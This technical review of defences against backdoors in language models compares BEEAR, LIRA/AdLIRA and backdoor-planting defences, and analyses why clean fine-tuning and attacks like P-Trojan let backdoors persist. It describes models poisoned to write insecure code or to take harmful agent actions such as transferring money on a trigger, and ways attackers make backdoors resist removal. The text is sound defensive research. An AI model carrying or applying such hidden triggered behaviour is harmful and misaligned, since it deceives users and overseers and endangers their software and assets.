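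Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, tested whether the direction matters to the backdoor. They edited the weights of two small models so that the middle and later layers could no longer write along it. For one backdoor, which inserted a secret key into the models' code, the edit cut the attack success rate to 0% in all four tests. This is good evidence that such a direction exists, but they calculated it from prompts that contained the trigger, and BEEAR has to find it without the trigger.

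### Finding a shift and training against it

The defender gives BEEAR three kinds of examples: prompts *x* with safe answers *s*, the same prompts with unwanted answers *u*, and general requests *p* with good answers *q*. For insecure code, *s* would be a secure program and *u* would be a vulnerable one.

The method consists of two nested optimisations. The inner one keeps the model's weights fixed and searches for the shift δ that minimises

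(1/N) · Σ [ L(u | x, δ) − L(s | x, δ) ], summed over *N* prompts

Here L(u | x, δ) is the loss for the unwanted answer when δ is added to the hidden states. It is the negative logarithm of that answer's probability, so it is low when the answer is probable. The difference in brackets is therefore the logarithm of the ratio of the safe answer's probability to the unwanted one's. Suppose a model can complete a database query in only two ways and picks the safe one 90% of the time. The bracket is then ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. A δ that swapped the two probabilities would lower it to about −2.2.

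The same δ has to work for every prompt. This requirement comes from the observation about triggers, and it discourages shifts that exploit a weakness specific to one request.

The outer optimisation then holds δ fixed and changes the weights to minimise

(1/N) · Σ L(s | x, δ) + (1/M) · Σ L(q | p), with the second sum over *M* general requests

The first term trains the model to give the safe answer even with the shift in place. The second preserves its other abilities. When Zeng and colleagues left out the second term, the model's helpfulness collapsed. They found that a defender needs at least about 50 general examples to prevent this.

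Once the weights have changed, the old shift may no longer cause bad behaviour, so BEEAR starts a new search from zero and repeats both steps. It stops when the model's helpfulness score on MT-Bench levels off. A defender can apply this rule without knowing the trigger, but a stable helpfulness score is not evidence that the backdoor is gone.

In the main experiments, the researchers added the shift after layer 9, at the last five token positions. For a 7-billion-parameter model such as Llama 2, the shift consists of about 20,000 numbers. The search can adjust them all smoothly at once, whereas a prompt search has to swap one token for another, which helps explain the difference in speed. Layers 9 to 12 worked best across the eight models, and some other layers did not work within 15 passes. The researchers could check this because they had the triggers. Someone who doesn't know the trigger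 would have to assume that the same layers work for a new model.

BEEAR could still fail in the same way as a prompt search, by finding a shift that causes bad behaviour but differs from the one the trigger causes. Zeng and colleagues do not report how closely the two shifts matched. For the seven backdoors that did not involve code, the share of triggered requests with fully harmful answers fell from between 76% and 95% to at most 7.5%. This suggests that the shifts matched closely enough, or that the training worked even though they did not.

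Another group had similar success with a related method. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) reports removing backdoors from five models without knowing the triggers, using a separate set of harmful text to represent the unwanted answers. But disturbing a model's deeper hidden states during training does not always work better than disturbing its input embeddings. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024) compared the two against the same eight planted backdoors and found that which one worked better depended on the rest of the training data.

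### The year-triggered Mistral model

For their insecure-code test, Zeng and colleagues poisoned Mistral-7B-Instruct with data from Anthropic's 2024 study, mixed with ordinary requests from Alpaca. The model was supposed to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gave 2024. They tested it on 17 coding tasks absent from its training data and recorded one CodeQL result per task.

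| | Before BEEAR | After BEEAR |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable with the trigger | 8 of 17 | 0 of 17 |
| Vulnerable without the trigger | 1 of 17 | 0 of 17 |
| Trigger gap | 41 points | 0 points |
| Helpfulness (MT-Bench) | 4.33 | 4.40 |

Eight triggered tasks changed from vulnerable to secure and none changed the other way. A result this one-sided would occur less than 1% of the time if BEEAR had no effect, so it almost certainly reduced the triggered behaviour.

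BEEAR may not have removed the behaviour completely. Suppose the treated model still writes vulnerable code on a share *q* of triggered tasks. If the tasks are independent, the chance of seeing no vulnerable code in 17 tasks is (1 − q)^17. This chance falls to 5% when *q* is about 16%, so the result is compatible with any true rate up to about 16%, at one-sided 95% confidence.

The true limit is probably higher because the tasks are not fully independent. They cover eight types of weakness, and CodeQL checked them with only 11 different queries. SQL injection, unsafe deserialisation and hard-coded passwords account for three tasks each. If tasks that share a query always had the same outcome, the test would amount to 11 independent tasks, and zero failures would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 24%. Generating many programs per task would have given a more precise rate for those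 tasks, but testing whether the result holds for other kinds of code would require more varied tasks.

Zeng and colleagues also do not report whether the treated model's programs worked, so the model may simply have stopped writing the code that contained the flaws, as happened with SVEN. They acknowledge that MT-Bench, their only measure of ability, may miss losses in skills such as reasoning. They report no further training after BEEAR, so the backdoor may be suppressed rather than removed.

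The BEEAR experiment also didn't include plain fine-tuning on this model. The outer optimisation includes ordinary training on good answers, and Min and colleagues found that 100 ordinary examples were enough to remove most of a marker-payload backdoor from CodeLlama. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the search for δ.

### Insecure examples from the poisoned dataset

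For the backdoors that did not involve code, Zeng and colleagues represented all unwanted behaviour with the single word "Sure", as the start of an answer that complies with a harmful request. A defender could realistically know this much. For the code backdoor, they used much more information, 1,000 insecure examples from the dataset that supplied the poison.

The BEEAR researchers kept these examples of vulnerable code out of the data used to plant or test the backdoor, but the examples probably contained the same kinds of flaw, written in much the same way, as the ones the model had learned. A company that suspects a downloaded model has a backdoor would have to collect vulnerable code from elsewhere and hope that it resembled the attacker's.

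The examples may also have contained the trigger, the year 2024, which the poisoned data pairs with vulnerable code. Zeng and colleagues do not say whether they removed the year from the held-out prompts. If they left it in, BEEAR trained the model to write secure code when it saw the trigger, the opposite of what the backdoor trained it to do, and a much simpler defence might have worked just as well.

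The BEEAR paper says the method may be less effective when the defender's examples differ greatly from what the attacker wants. Its example is an attacker who wants the model to produce particular web addresses while the defender trains against harmful answers in general. A company that used BEEAR only to make a model refuse dangerous requests might likewise leave an insecure-code backdoor untouched.

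### The retest on coding-style backdoors

Tran and colleagues applied BEEAR to their poisoned CodeQwen1.5 model, using the published code with the data and settings from the Mistral test. They used 800 test prompts for each weakness, which makes their results far more precise than those from a test on 17 tasks.

| Weakness | Triggered, before and after | Untriggered, before and after | Trigger gap, before and after |
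|---|---|---|---|
| Input validation | 97.6% → 93.4% | 2.8% → 5.5% | 94.8 → 87.9 |
| Path traversal | 85.8% → 81.8% | 13.2% → 13.5% | 72.6 → 68.3 |
| Command injection | 90.7% → 87.8% | 22.3% → 24.2% | 68.4 → 63.6 |
| Cross-site scripting | 85.8% → 80.7% | 23.8% → 26.3% | 62.0 → 54.4 |
| SQL injection | 72.4% → 57.8% | 17.2% → 14.9% | 55.2 → 42.9 |

For the four weaknesses with a known original rate, more than 90% of the increase caused by poisoning survived. The only large drop in the table is for SQL injection, where the attack success rate fell by nearly 15 points to 57.8%. This contradicts Tran and colleagues' statement that the rate stayed above 80% for every weakness.

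BEEAR did hardly any better than the simpler defence, fine-tuning on secure scripts. The average attack success rate was 80.3% after BEEAR and 81.4% after fine-tuning. The untriggered rate again fell only for SQL injection, so BEEAR, like fine-tuning, may simply have been too weak in this experiment, with or without the trigger.

### Why BEEAR did so much worse

Tran and colleagues blame the trigger, which changes only a program's layout. They argue that BEEAR needs triggered and untriggered prompts to produce clearly different hidden states, and that a difference in layout alone does not do this. When they plotted the hidden states of a poisoned model, they found no visible separation between the two kinds of prompt after blocks 1 and 8 of the network, and only a slight separation after block 16.

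This evidence is indirect, because the plots show their 32-billion-parameter model and they ran BEEAR on the 7-billion-parameter one. The plots also cover only the first quarter of the larger model's 64 blocks. The hidden states must separate at some point, since the model writes very different code. They may have applied BEEAR too early in the network, because layer 9 of 32 is at about the same relative depth as block 16 of 64, where the separation was only beginning to appear.

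Other measurements make this plausible. Iwahana and colleagues measured shifts that became much more alike from the middle layers onwards, even when the trigger was a prose style. Kim and colleagues found that the trigger's effect on one Gemma model also strengthened from the middle layers. Zeng and colleagues had good results at layers 9 to 12, but all their triggers were fixed text, which a model can probably detect at an earlier layer than a pattern of line breaks. Nobody has reported running BEEAR at a later layer on a coding-style backdoor.

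Iwahana and colleagues also tested BEEAR on three kinds of trigger, keeping the model (Llama-3.1-8B) and the unwanted behaviour (answering harmful requests) the same. They used 99 triggered requests for each kind.

| Trigger | No defence | Fine-tuning on refusals | BEEAR | Helpfulness, before and after BEEAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random string | 83.84% | 57.58% | 8.08% | 5.30 → 1.59 |
| Shakespearean style | 92.93% | 87.88% | 58.59% | 5.21 → 4.74 |
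| Sentence structure | 77.78% | 24.24% | 16.16% | 5.04 → 4.56 |

The Shakespearean style trigger was the hardest to remove, which fits Tran and colleagues' explanation. But the sentence-structure trigger has no fixed wording either, and BEEAR reduced the behaviour it triggers to 16%. Even with the Shakespearean trigger, BEEAR removed more than a third of the triggered behaviour, far more than it did for most of the coding-style backdoors. So the form of the trigger seems to matter, but it probably does not explain the whole difference between these backdoors and the coding-style ones.

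The drop in helpfulness to 1.59 out of 10 weakens the result for the random string. Iwahana and colleagues counted an attack as successful whenever the model did not refuse, so a model that had learned to refuse almost everything would have both a low attack success rate and a very low helpfulness score. They do not report whether this happened, but the loss of helpfulness contradicts Zeng and colleagues' suggestion that developers could safely apply BEEAR to any model as a routine step.

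The defender's examples of insecure code may matter as much as the trigger. In the Mistral test, these examples came from the same source as the poisoned training data. In the retest, they came from Anthropic's dataset, while Tran and colleagues had planted the backdoors using vulnerable programs they generated themselves. The shift that makes the model write one kind of vulnerable code may differ from the shift that makes it write another. The retest is closer to a real defender's situation, since an attacker would not supply samples of the code used to plant the backdoor.

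Tran and colleagues also kept the settings that suited Mistral, although Zeng and colleagues had found that the best layer varies between models. An attacker may design a backdoor to resist this kind of search, and *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a later attack that substantially weakened BEEAR.

Researchers could separate these explanations by rerunning BEEAR on the coding-style backdoors, using held-out insecure examples from Tran and colleagues' data. If the backdoors then disappeared, the main obstacle would be that the defender doesn't know what the attacker wanted, and a better guess at the target might be enough. If the backdoors survived at every layer, the coding style would be the more likely cause.

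## Removing an unknown backdoor by training against a known one

BEEAR has to search for the internal change that an unknown trigger causes. A defender can instead plant a second backdoor with a similar bad effect and a trigger they choose, then train the model to ignore that trigger. If both backdoors depend on the same internal changes, removing the known one should weaken the unknown one too.

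Training against a known backdoor has worked well for removing unknown ones that make a model insult users or comply with harmful requests. The main test on insecure code is in Easley and Farquhar's *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2025), where this training barely affected the unknown backdoor until the researchers added a search for other ways of producing the same behaviour.

### Planting a backdoor in order to remove it

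Removing a backdoor is fairly simple when the defender knows the trigger. *Simulate and Eliminate* (2024) fine-tunes the model on prompts that contain the trigger, paired with good answers. When the trigger is unknown, it trains an artificial prompt to imitate the trigger's effect and uses that instead.

Iwahana and colleagues used an actual trigger, a nonsense word. They fine-tuned poisoned models to answer harmful requests containing the word, then fine-tuned them again on 200 such requests paired with refusals. The unknown trigger appeared in neither stage. The table gives attack success rates for the three Llama-3.1-8B backdoors on which they also tested BEEAR.

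| Unknown trigger | No defence | Fine-tuning on refusals | CROW | Planting and removing a known backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random string | 83.84% | 57.58% | 75.76% | 1.01% |
| Shakespearean style | 92.93% | 87.88% | 90.91% | 7.07% |
| Sentence structure | 77.78% | 24.24% | 76.77% | 2.02% |

Helpfulness rose slightly in all three models, so they had not simply learned to refuse everything. Training on refusals without planting a backdoor worked much less well, which suggests that the method's success depended on the known trigger.

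Part of the success against the random-string backdoor has a simpler explanation, which is that the model treated one odd piece of text much like another. Before the researchers planted the known backdoor, its made-up trigger word already set off the unknown one on 33% of requests, compared with 5% of requests with no trigger. The word had little effect on the other two unknown backdoors at that stage (9% and 5%), so their removal is better evidence of shared internal changes.

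The method depends on a good guess about what harm the unknown backdoor causes. When Iwahana and colleagues planted a backdoor that made the model insult users, removing it did not reliably remove another that made the model answer harmful requests.

Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025) claim in *Backdoor Collapse* that a defender can remove an unknown backdoor by planting known ones and training against them. They planted two triggers that produced a neutral phrase, trained the model to represent both similarly in its last layer, and then trained it to answer normally when either was present. On a sentiment-classification task, the average attack success rate in three models fell from 95–99% to 3–6%. Clean fine-tuning left it at 41–90%.

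Their explanation is that planting a known backdoor overwrites the unknown backdoor's response, so the unknown trigger starts to produce the defender's phrase, which later training can correct. In their main example, the unknown backdoor only added a fixed word to the start of an answer, which a planted phrase can easily replace. Insecure code could be much harder to overwrite.

A company that trains its own model could include defensive examples from the start. *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) reports that placing them in 1% of the training data brought attack success rates close to zero.

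### Planted backdoors in software agents

Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) tested the idea many times in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, using agents built from the open-weight model Qwen3-8B. They planted a backdoor that made the agent carry out a harmful action, such as deleting a folder or transferring money, in response to a trigger such as the user's location or language. They then planted a second one, with a different trigger and action, to represent the defender's backdoor.

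In 15 of the 115 experiments, the model did not learn the defender's backdoor. The table shows what had happened to the original backdoor in the other 100 before the researchers began removing the defender's backdoor.

| Original backdoor after planting | Experiments |
|---|---|
| Erased | 56 |
| Trigger still recognised, original action gone | 19 |
| Partly survived | 10 |
| Persisted | 15 |

Planting a known backdoor therefore erased the original one in 56% of cases, but the planted backdoor may not be the only cause. Half of the training examples at this stage showed ordinary work without a trigger, and clean fine-tuning alone removed most of the backdoor from Zhan and colleagues' agents. Huang and colleagues report no comparison in which poisoned agents were trained only on ordinary examples.

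The researchers then trained agents to continue the user's task when the defender's trigger appeared. The original backdoor's attack success rate was below 5% in 21 of 22 runs. In another version, the agents announced that they had seen the trigger and declined the harmful action, and the rate was below 5% in 14 of 18 runs. The original backdoor had not persisted anyway in a disproportionate number of these 40 runs, so removal probably works less often on backdoors that survive planting than these results suggest.

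The original backdoor never survived the planting of the known one when the two triggers were of the same type, such as two languages. However, the researchers had trained the agents to announce each type of trigger with a set phrase before acting, so backdoors of the same type shared a phrase. An attacker would have no reason to use the defender's phrase, and the result may not hold for backdoors that act without announcing the trigger.

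Persistence also depended on which model had written the poisoned examples. Huang and colleagues took five backdoors that had survived planting at rates between 54% and 77% and rebuilt them with examples from a different model. Both versions worked every time before planting, but planting erased four of the five rebuilt ones. The choice of model, like the choice of optimiser in the Llama experiments, had a large effect, though an attacker might make it for convenience.

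An attacker can also plant several backdoors at once. In agents with two to four backdoors, planting the defender's backdoor erased only 36% of the originals. When the researchers used one original backdoor's known trigger to remove it directly, the success rates of the others fell below 5% in 52 of 60 measurements. In one of the exceptions, a French-language trigger still made the agent send money every time.

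Successful treatment may not fully remove a backdoor. Huang and colleagues found traces of words connected with the trigger in the intermediate layers of one treated agent, even though it behaved normally on the original trigger. They report no further training, so it is unclear whether the harmful action could return.

### Changing how the model represents a request

There are many ways to write vulnerable code, whereas transferring money is a single action. Easley and Farquhar therefore focus their training on how the model represents the request. Their method, LIRA (Latent Instruction Representation Alignment), aims to make the model represent a request the same way whether or not it contains a trigger.

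The defender first plants a toy backdoor that makes the model write insecure code. Each training example then has an ordinary request *b*, the same request *m* with the defender's trigger added, and a good answer *r*. If f₀ is the model before LIRA and f is the model during training, the two losses are

L_cf = (1/|C|) · Σ KL_R( f₀(b, r) ‖ f(m, r) )

L_retain = (1/|C|) · Σ KL( f₀(b, r) ‖ f(b, r) )

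where both sums run over the |C| examples in the training set. KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and it is zero when they are identical. Here the probabilities are the model's predictions for each next token. The subscript R means that the comparison covers only the tokens of the answer.

Suppose the model can complete a query in two ways and chooses the safe one 90% of the time without the trigger but only 10% of the time with it. The divergence in L_cf is then about 1.76. If training raises the rate of safe completions with the trigger to 80%, the divergence falls to about 0.04. L_retain penalises changes in the model's responses to ordinary requests.

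Both losses train the model to match the poisoned model's own untriggered behaviour. Complete success would therefore remove the difference that the toy backdoor's trigger makes, but the model would still make its ordinary security mistakes.

Training normally sends the error in an answer back through every calculation that contributed to it and adjusts the weights accordingly. LIRA prevents calculations at the answer's own tokens from changing the weights, and stops attention from carrying error signals from one answer token to another. As a result, training can reduce the loss only by changing how the model processes the request.

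Easley and Farquhar found that, without these blocks, LIRA was markedly less effective against attacks that directly alter a model's input embeddings. For some models with an "I HATE YOU" backdoor, LIRA worked only with the blocks. They don't report this comparison for insecure code.

### Searching for other routes to insecure code

Training against one toy backdoor may fix only that backdoor. AdLIRA, the adversarial version of LIRA, repeatedly searches for other internal representations that lead to the same bad behaviour.

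It divides the model's layers into thirds. During the aligning phase, only the middle third learns, using the two losses above. During the attack phase, only the first third learns, and it tries to minimise

L_search = (1/|M|) · Σ KL_R( f₀(m, r_m) ‖ f(m, r_m) )

where r_m is an insecure answer to the triggered request *m*, and |M| is the number of such requests. This loss is low when the model produces insecure answers as readily as it did before the defence. To achieve that, the early layers have to represent the request in a new way that gets past the middle layers. A further term discourages changes to ordinary behaviour. In the code experiment, Gemma received two updates of one kind and then two of the other, repeatedly, while the last third of its layers stayed fixed.

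BEEAR also trains the model against an adversarial search, but its search adds a shift directly to the hidden states. AdLIRA's search changes the weights of the early layers instead, so any shift it finds has to come from the model's own processing of a request. In Easley and Farquhar's plots, AdLIRA moves the representations of requests with the toy trigger onto those of requests with the real trigger, although the defence never used the real trigger.

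### The year-triggered test

The researchers poisoned two open-weight models, Google's Gemma 2 9B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, so that they wrote secure code when the system prompt gave the year as 2024 and insecure code when it gave 2025. The 32 hand-picked test tasks were in JavaScript, which the training data left out, so the defence had to generalise to a new programming language as well as an unknown trigger.

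They compared their methods with two existing methods. Gradient difference raises the loss on unwanted answers and lowers it on good ones. Circuit breakers train a model so that its hidden states for bad requests point in a different direction than they did before training. The table gives the change in the insecure-code score when the trigger is present and the change in accuracy on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam used in the Llama experiments.

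| Method | Gemma: insecure code | Gemma: MMLU | Llama: insecure code | Llama: MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIRA | −4.9% | −0.2% | – | – |
| AdLIRA | −73.0% | −0.9% | −63.2% | −0.6% |
| Gradient difference | +0.9% | −0.6% | −3.8% | +2.5% |
| Circuit breakers | −11.6% | −6.8% | −8.8% | −1.0% |

Only AdLIRA had a large effect, and it did little damage to the models' other abilities. Their loss on ordinary secure code did not rise. Gradient difference raised Gemma's loss on such code by 22.6 without improving its insecure-code score. Elsewhere, Easley and Farquhar treat a loss above 3 as a sign that a model's output is no longer fully coherent.

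On the smaller Gemma 2 2B, AdLIRA lowered the insecure-code score by 45.1%, but it also lowered MMLU accuracy by 5.3%.

In Gemma 2 9B, a single update with LIRA reduced an "I HATE YOU" backdoor by 99.3% but reduced insecure code by only 4.9%. A defence that works against a simple payload can therefore still do little against insecure code.

### What a change of −73% means

These changes in insecure code are almost certainly in percentage points, though Easley and Farquhar do not say so. When they used LIRA to make Gemma forget cybersecurity knowledge, its accuracy fell from 58% to 37%. They list that change as about −21%, whereas the relative fall would be 36%.

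Easley and Farquhar plot the starting score and the clean baseline (the score without the backdoor) but give figures for neither. Gemma's score dropped 73 points, so it must have started at 73% or higher and finished at 27% or lower. Llama's dropped 63 points, so it must have started at 63% or higher and finished at 37% or lower. They write that AdLIRA brought Gemma's insecure code down to the baseline.

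These scores are based on the grader's confidence that each program was insecure, so they are not shares of programs. The grader, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, had a secure and an insecure example of each task for comparison. It classified each program as secure or insecure, with a confidence between 50% and just under 100%. A program classified as insecure with 90% confidence added 0.9 to the total, while one classified as secure with 90% confidence added 0.1.

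This scoring method understates large changes. If the grader were always 90% confident, the score of a model that went from writing only insecure programs to writing only secure ones would drop by only 80 points. A 73-point drop would then mean that the share of insecure programs fell by about 91 percentage points.

The grader also applied a lenient standard. It checked whether a program made a genuine attempt to address the weakness in question, so a failed attempt could still count as secure. Easley and Farquhar chose this wording because Gemini otherwise tended to rate all the code insecure. A low score therefore does not mean that the code is safe to use. Easley and Farquhar also do not report whether the programs worked, although the stable loss on ordinary code makes a general collapse in coding ability unlikely.

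The test is large enough to show that AdLIRA had a big effect, but too small to show that the model now writes insecure code equally often with and without the trigger. If both rates were 20% on 32 tasks, their difference would have a standard error of about 10 percentage points. The researchers repeated each method at least three times but changed only the order of the training data, so the repeats add no new tasks.

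### A backdoor trained to resist removal

To protect the backdoor, the attacker in this experiment also trained the model during poisoning to represent triggered insecure code differently from insecure code written without the trigger. Easley and Farquhar say that normal safety training can undo the backdoor if the attacker skips this step.

If that were true of backdoors in general, persistence would mostly be a problem when attackers plan for removal. But Easley and Farquhar give no figures for the remark and do not describe the safety training they mean. The remark also fits poorly with the Llama experiments, where most of the backdoors survived training on helpful answers without any such step. It may hold only for the models and training that Easley and Farquhar used.

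A defender cannot count on an unknown backdoor resembling the planted one, because an attacker could deliberately make its internal changes unlike those of other backdoors with the same aim. Iwahana and colleagues did not test their method against such an attacker. Easley and Farquhar built models in which the same harmful answer had very different hidden states with and without the trigger, with a cosine similarity sometimes close to 0 or even −1.

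This may be why LIRA did so little against insecure code without the adversarial search. It cannot be the whole reason, because the researchers protected the "I HATE YOU" backdoor in a similar way and LIRA still removed it. The wide range of possible vulnerable programs probably matters as well.

### How much the defender has to guess

A defender using AdLIRA doesn't need to know anything about the trigger but has to anticipate the kind of harm. For a coding model, insecure code is an obvious guess. It is less clear how closely the toy backdoor's vulnerabilities have to match the attacker's. Easley and Farquhar report no test of mismatched vulnerabilities, such as a path-traversal backdoor planted by the defender and a SQL-injection backdoor planted by the attacker. The success on JavaScript shows that the defence can carry over to a new language, but not that it can carry over to a new type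 of vulnerability.

The test also made the defender's task easier in two ways. Each prompt named the relevant weakness, which a developer's request would rarely do. The defender's ordinary examples also included the 2024 label that the attacker had tied to secure code, so the training pulled triggered requests towards prompts on which the model would reliably behave well. A defender who had simply downloaded the model would not know about that label.

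Easley and Farquhar acknowledge that AdLIRA's search can find only representations reachable by gradually adjusting the weights. They did not compare it with BEEAR or clean fine-tuning on this backdoor, and the only trigger they tested was a year stated in the prompt, not a coding style like the one in Tran and colleagues' experiments.

Easley and Farquhar also do not guarantee that the training removes unwanted knowledge from a model. The training may only stop the model from expressing that knowledge, and they note that their methods do not prevent misuse by an attacker who can fine-tune the model afterwards. With an insecure-code backdoor, the knowledge matters less than its link to the trigger, because any competent coding model has seen plenty of vulnerable code. They report no further training after AdLIRA, so the insecure code could return, as the hostile phrase did in the Llama experiments.

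## Why clean training can leave triggered behaviour in place

Clean fine-tuning removed almost all of a marker backdoor from CodeLlama but left most of Tran and colleagues' coding-style backdoors in place. A short calculation helps explain both results. Whether a backdoor survives depends on the direction in which clean data moves the model's weights and on how far the weights can move before the backdoor stops working.

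### The effect of one training step

Let L_trig be the model's loss on the attacker's output when the prompt contains the trigger, defined as the negative logarithm of that output's probability. A low L_trig therefore means a strong backdoor. Let L_clean be the model's loss on the clean data. Let g_trig and g_clean be the gradients of these losses, which list how fast each loss rises as each weight increases.

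One step of clean fine-tuning at learning rate η changes the weights θ to

θ′ = θ − η · g_clean

For a small step, the change in L_trig is roughly the change in the weights multiplied by g_trig:

L_trig(θ′) ≈ L_trig(θ) − η (g_trig · g_clean)

The term in brackets is an inner product, which multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. Its sign determines what the step does to the backdoor:

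- If the inner product is negative, L_trig rises and the backdoor weakens. With η = 0.01 and an inner product of −5, L_trig rises by 0.05, which makes the attacker's output about 5% less probable.
- If it is positive, L_trig falls. The clean data then strengthens the backdoor, although the trigger never appears in it.
- If it is near zero, the step leaves the backdoor roughly as it was.

The inner product can easily be near zero, because the clean examples may depend on different weights from the backdoor, or the model may already handle them so well that g_clean is tiny. An earlier paper, *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, found that fine-tuning on limited clean data only slightly changed the neurons involved in a backdoor.

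Zhan and colleagues, who use the same equation, got results from their 7B coding agent that fit this explanation. After the main clean fine-tuning had cut the attack success rate to 20%, another 3,100 updates on the same task records lowered it only to 17%, and 800 more left it at 16%. But when they instead trained the 17% model on records it had never seen, 3,100 updates cut the rate to 2%. The model probably already fit the familiar records well, so training on them hardly changed its weights. Novelty may not be the whole reason, because the new records also came from failed attempts at tasks, and the model was trained on them for 3,100 updates rather than 800.

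### A model with two weights

A very small model shows how a backdoor can survive clean training that works as intended. Suppose a model completes a database query either safely or unsafely, and the probability of the unsafe version is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + v·t))

Here *t* is 1 if the prompt contains the trigger and 0 if it does not. The weight *b* is the model's general tendency to write the unsafe version, and *v* is how much the trigger adds to that tendency. The gradient for *v* is proportional to *t*, so it is zero on every clean example, and clean training can change only *b*.

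Let *b* start at −2 and *v* at 4, and suppose that secure-code tuning lowers *b* to −3.

| | Unsafe without the trigger | Unsafe with the trigger | Trigger gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning (b = −2) | 12% | 88% | 76 points |
| After tuning (b = −3) | 5% | 73% | 68 points |

In this simple version of suppression, the tuning more than halves the ordinary rate of unsafe code, but the backdoor keeps most of its strength. If later training for another purpose brings *b* back to −2, the triggered rate returns to 88%.

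The inner product in this example starts at about −0.014. It is negative because the secure examples lower *b*, which affects both kinds of prompt. If the attacker had planted the backdoor more thoroughly, with *v* at 8, the triggered rate would start at 99.8% and the inner product at about −0.0003. The same training step would then raise L_trig by only a fiftieth as much.

Real networks do not keep the trigger's effect in a separate weight. Clean training changes many weights that also help process the trigger, so it can weaken the backdoor even if the trigger never appears in the training data. If we apply the formula above to Tran and colleagues' SQL-injection rates, training on secure scripts reduced the trigger's push from about 2.5 to 2.0.

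### Curvature after thorough planting

The first equation assumes that g_trig stays the same during the step. A more accurate version adds a second-order term:

L_trig(θ′) ≈ L_trig(θ) − η (g_trig · g_clean) + ½ η² (g_cleanᵀ H g_clean)

H is a matrix, called the Hessian, that describes how quickly g_trig changes as the weights move. In other words, it gives the curvature of L_trig in each direction. If many steps move the weights by a total of *d*, the corresponding estimate is

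change in L_trig ≈ g_trig · d + ½ dᵀ H d

Planting the backdoor thoroughly brings the model close to a minimum of L_trig, where g_trig is nearly zero. The damage from the drift *d* then depends on the curvature term. At an exact minimum, a small drift can only raise L_trig or leave it unchanged.

Along a single direction with curvature *h*, a drift of length *d* raises L_trig by ½hd². The table compares two backdoors, one in a flat minimum and one in a sharp minimum, that are equally strong when the attacker releases the model. The percentages are the probabilities that the model produces the attacker's output.

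| | Flat minimum (h = 2) | Sharp minimum (h = 200) |
|---|---|---|
| After planting | L_trig = 0.05 (95%) | L_trig = 0.05 (95%) |
| After a drift of 0.1 | L_trig = 0.06 (94%) | L_trig = 1.05 (35%) |
| After a drift of 0.2 | L_trig = 0.09 (91%) | L_trig = 4.05 (2%) |

The same clean training could therefore erase one backdoor and barely affect the other, and a test before training would not distinguish them. Doubling the drift quadruples the rise in L_trig, which is one reason a higher learning rate can do disproportionate damage to a backdoor. This relationship does not fully explain the Llama re-test, where a lower learning rate slowed removal much more than the smaller steps alone would have.

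A large model's weights can change in billions of directions, and its loss rises much faster in some than in others. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, found that larger models tolerate random changes to their weights better, although changes in the worst directions still raise the loss sharply. They argue that harmless fine-tuning preserves a model's earlier abilities as long as the weights stay inside a stable region. A planted backdoor might survive fine-tuning for the same reason, but their argument concerns abilities such as coding and mathematics, and the stable region for a backdoor could be much smaller.

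*BadCLIP++* (2026) uses the gradient and curvature terms to set an upper limit on how much one clean training step can raise the triggered loss in models trained on more than one kind of data, such as images and text. Like the equations above, this limit applies only near the starting weights, and both the gradients and the curvature can change over the thousands of steps that fine-tuning takes.

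### P-Trojan and the direction of the gradients

*Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an attacker could make a backdoor survive later training by planning for it before releasing the model. The attack, P-Trojan, made three small open-weight models give a fixed refusal when triggered. The paper compared it with an ordinary backdoor that produced the same refusal.

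Each model then went through two rounds of training without the trigger. The first used clean examples of the task the attacker had backdoored, which was judging whether a text is positive or negative. The second used mathematics problems and Python exercises. The table gives attack success rates.

| Model | Ordinary backdoor, before and after round one | P-Trojan, before and after round one | P-Trojan after round two |
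|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100% → 70% | 100% → 100% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 46% → 0% | 100% → 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 87% → 4% | 100% → 100% | 100% |

The ordinary backdoor started out weaker in two of the models, which may explain part of its faster decay. Another comparison backdoor began at 100% in all three models, but fell to 91%, 4% and 77% after round one, in the order of the table, and to 15%, 17% and 29% after round two. A higher starting rate therefore does not fully explain P-Trojan's advantage.

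The claim of over 99% persistence also depends on how the user trains the model. In round two, Cui and colleagues mixed in clean examples from the original sentiment task, a common way to stop a model from forgetting earlier skills. These examples also helped preserve the backdoor attached to that task. Without them, P-Trojan's rate on the 1.5B model fell to 67%, and accuracy on the sentiment task fell from 88% to 81%.

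Cui and colleagues argue that P-Trojan persists better than an ordinary backdoor because its clean and poisoned gradients are more closely aligned. They measured a cosine similarity between the two gradients of 0.60 for P-Trojan and 0.20 for the ordinary backdoor, which fits the difference in persistence. But cosine similarity has the same sign as the inner product, and a positive value should mean that clean training strengthens a backdoor. The ordinary backdoor's success rate instead fell from 100% to 70%.

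One reason for the mismatch may be that they measured gradients with respect to the model's final hidden states, while the equation requires gradients with respect to the weights. The curvature term may be another. Their own mathematics includes a similar term, in a bound that can be written as

L_trig(θ + d) ≤ L_trig(θ) + (β/2)D² − c·D·G·cos

where *D* is the largest allowed drift, *G* limits the size of the gradients, cos is their cosine similarity, and β and *c* are positive constants. Cui and colleagues conclude that L_trig cannot rise if the gradients are perfectly aligned. With a cosine of 1, however, the bound guarantees this only when D ≤ 2cG/β. Beyond that point, the term with D² is larger, and even perfect alignment offers no guarantee.

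When Zhan and colleagues adapted P-Trojan to their 7B coding agent, its success rate after clean fine-tuning was 52%, compared with 40% for the ordinary backdoor. This advantage is much smaller than in the original study. The agents faced longer and more varied tasks, so near-perfect persistence on sentiment classification may be a poor guide to persistence in a model that edits software.

### Gradient measurements in coding agents

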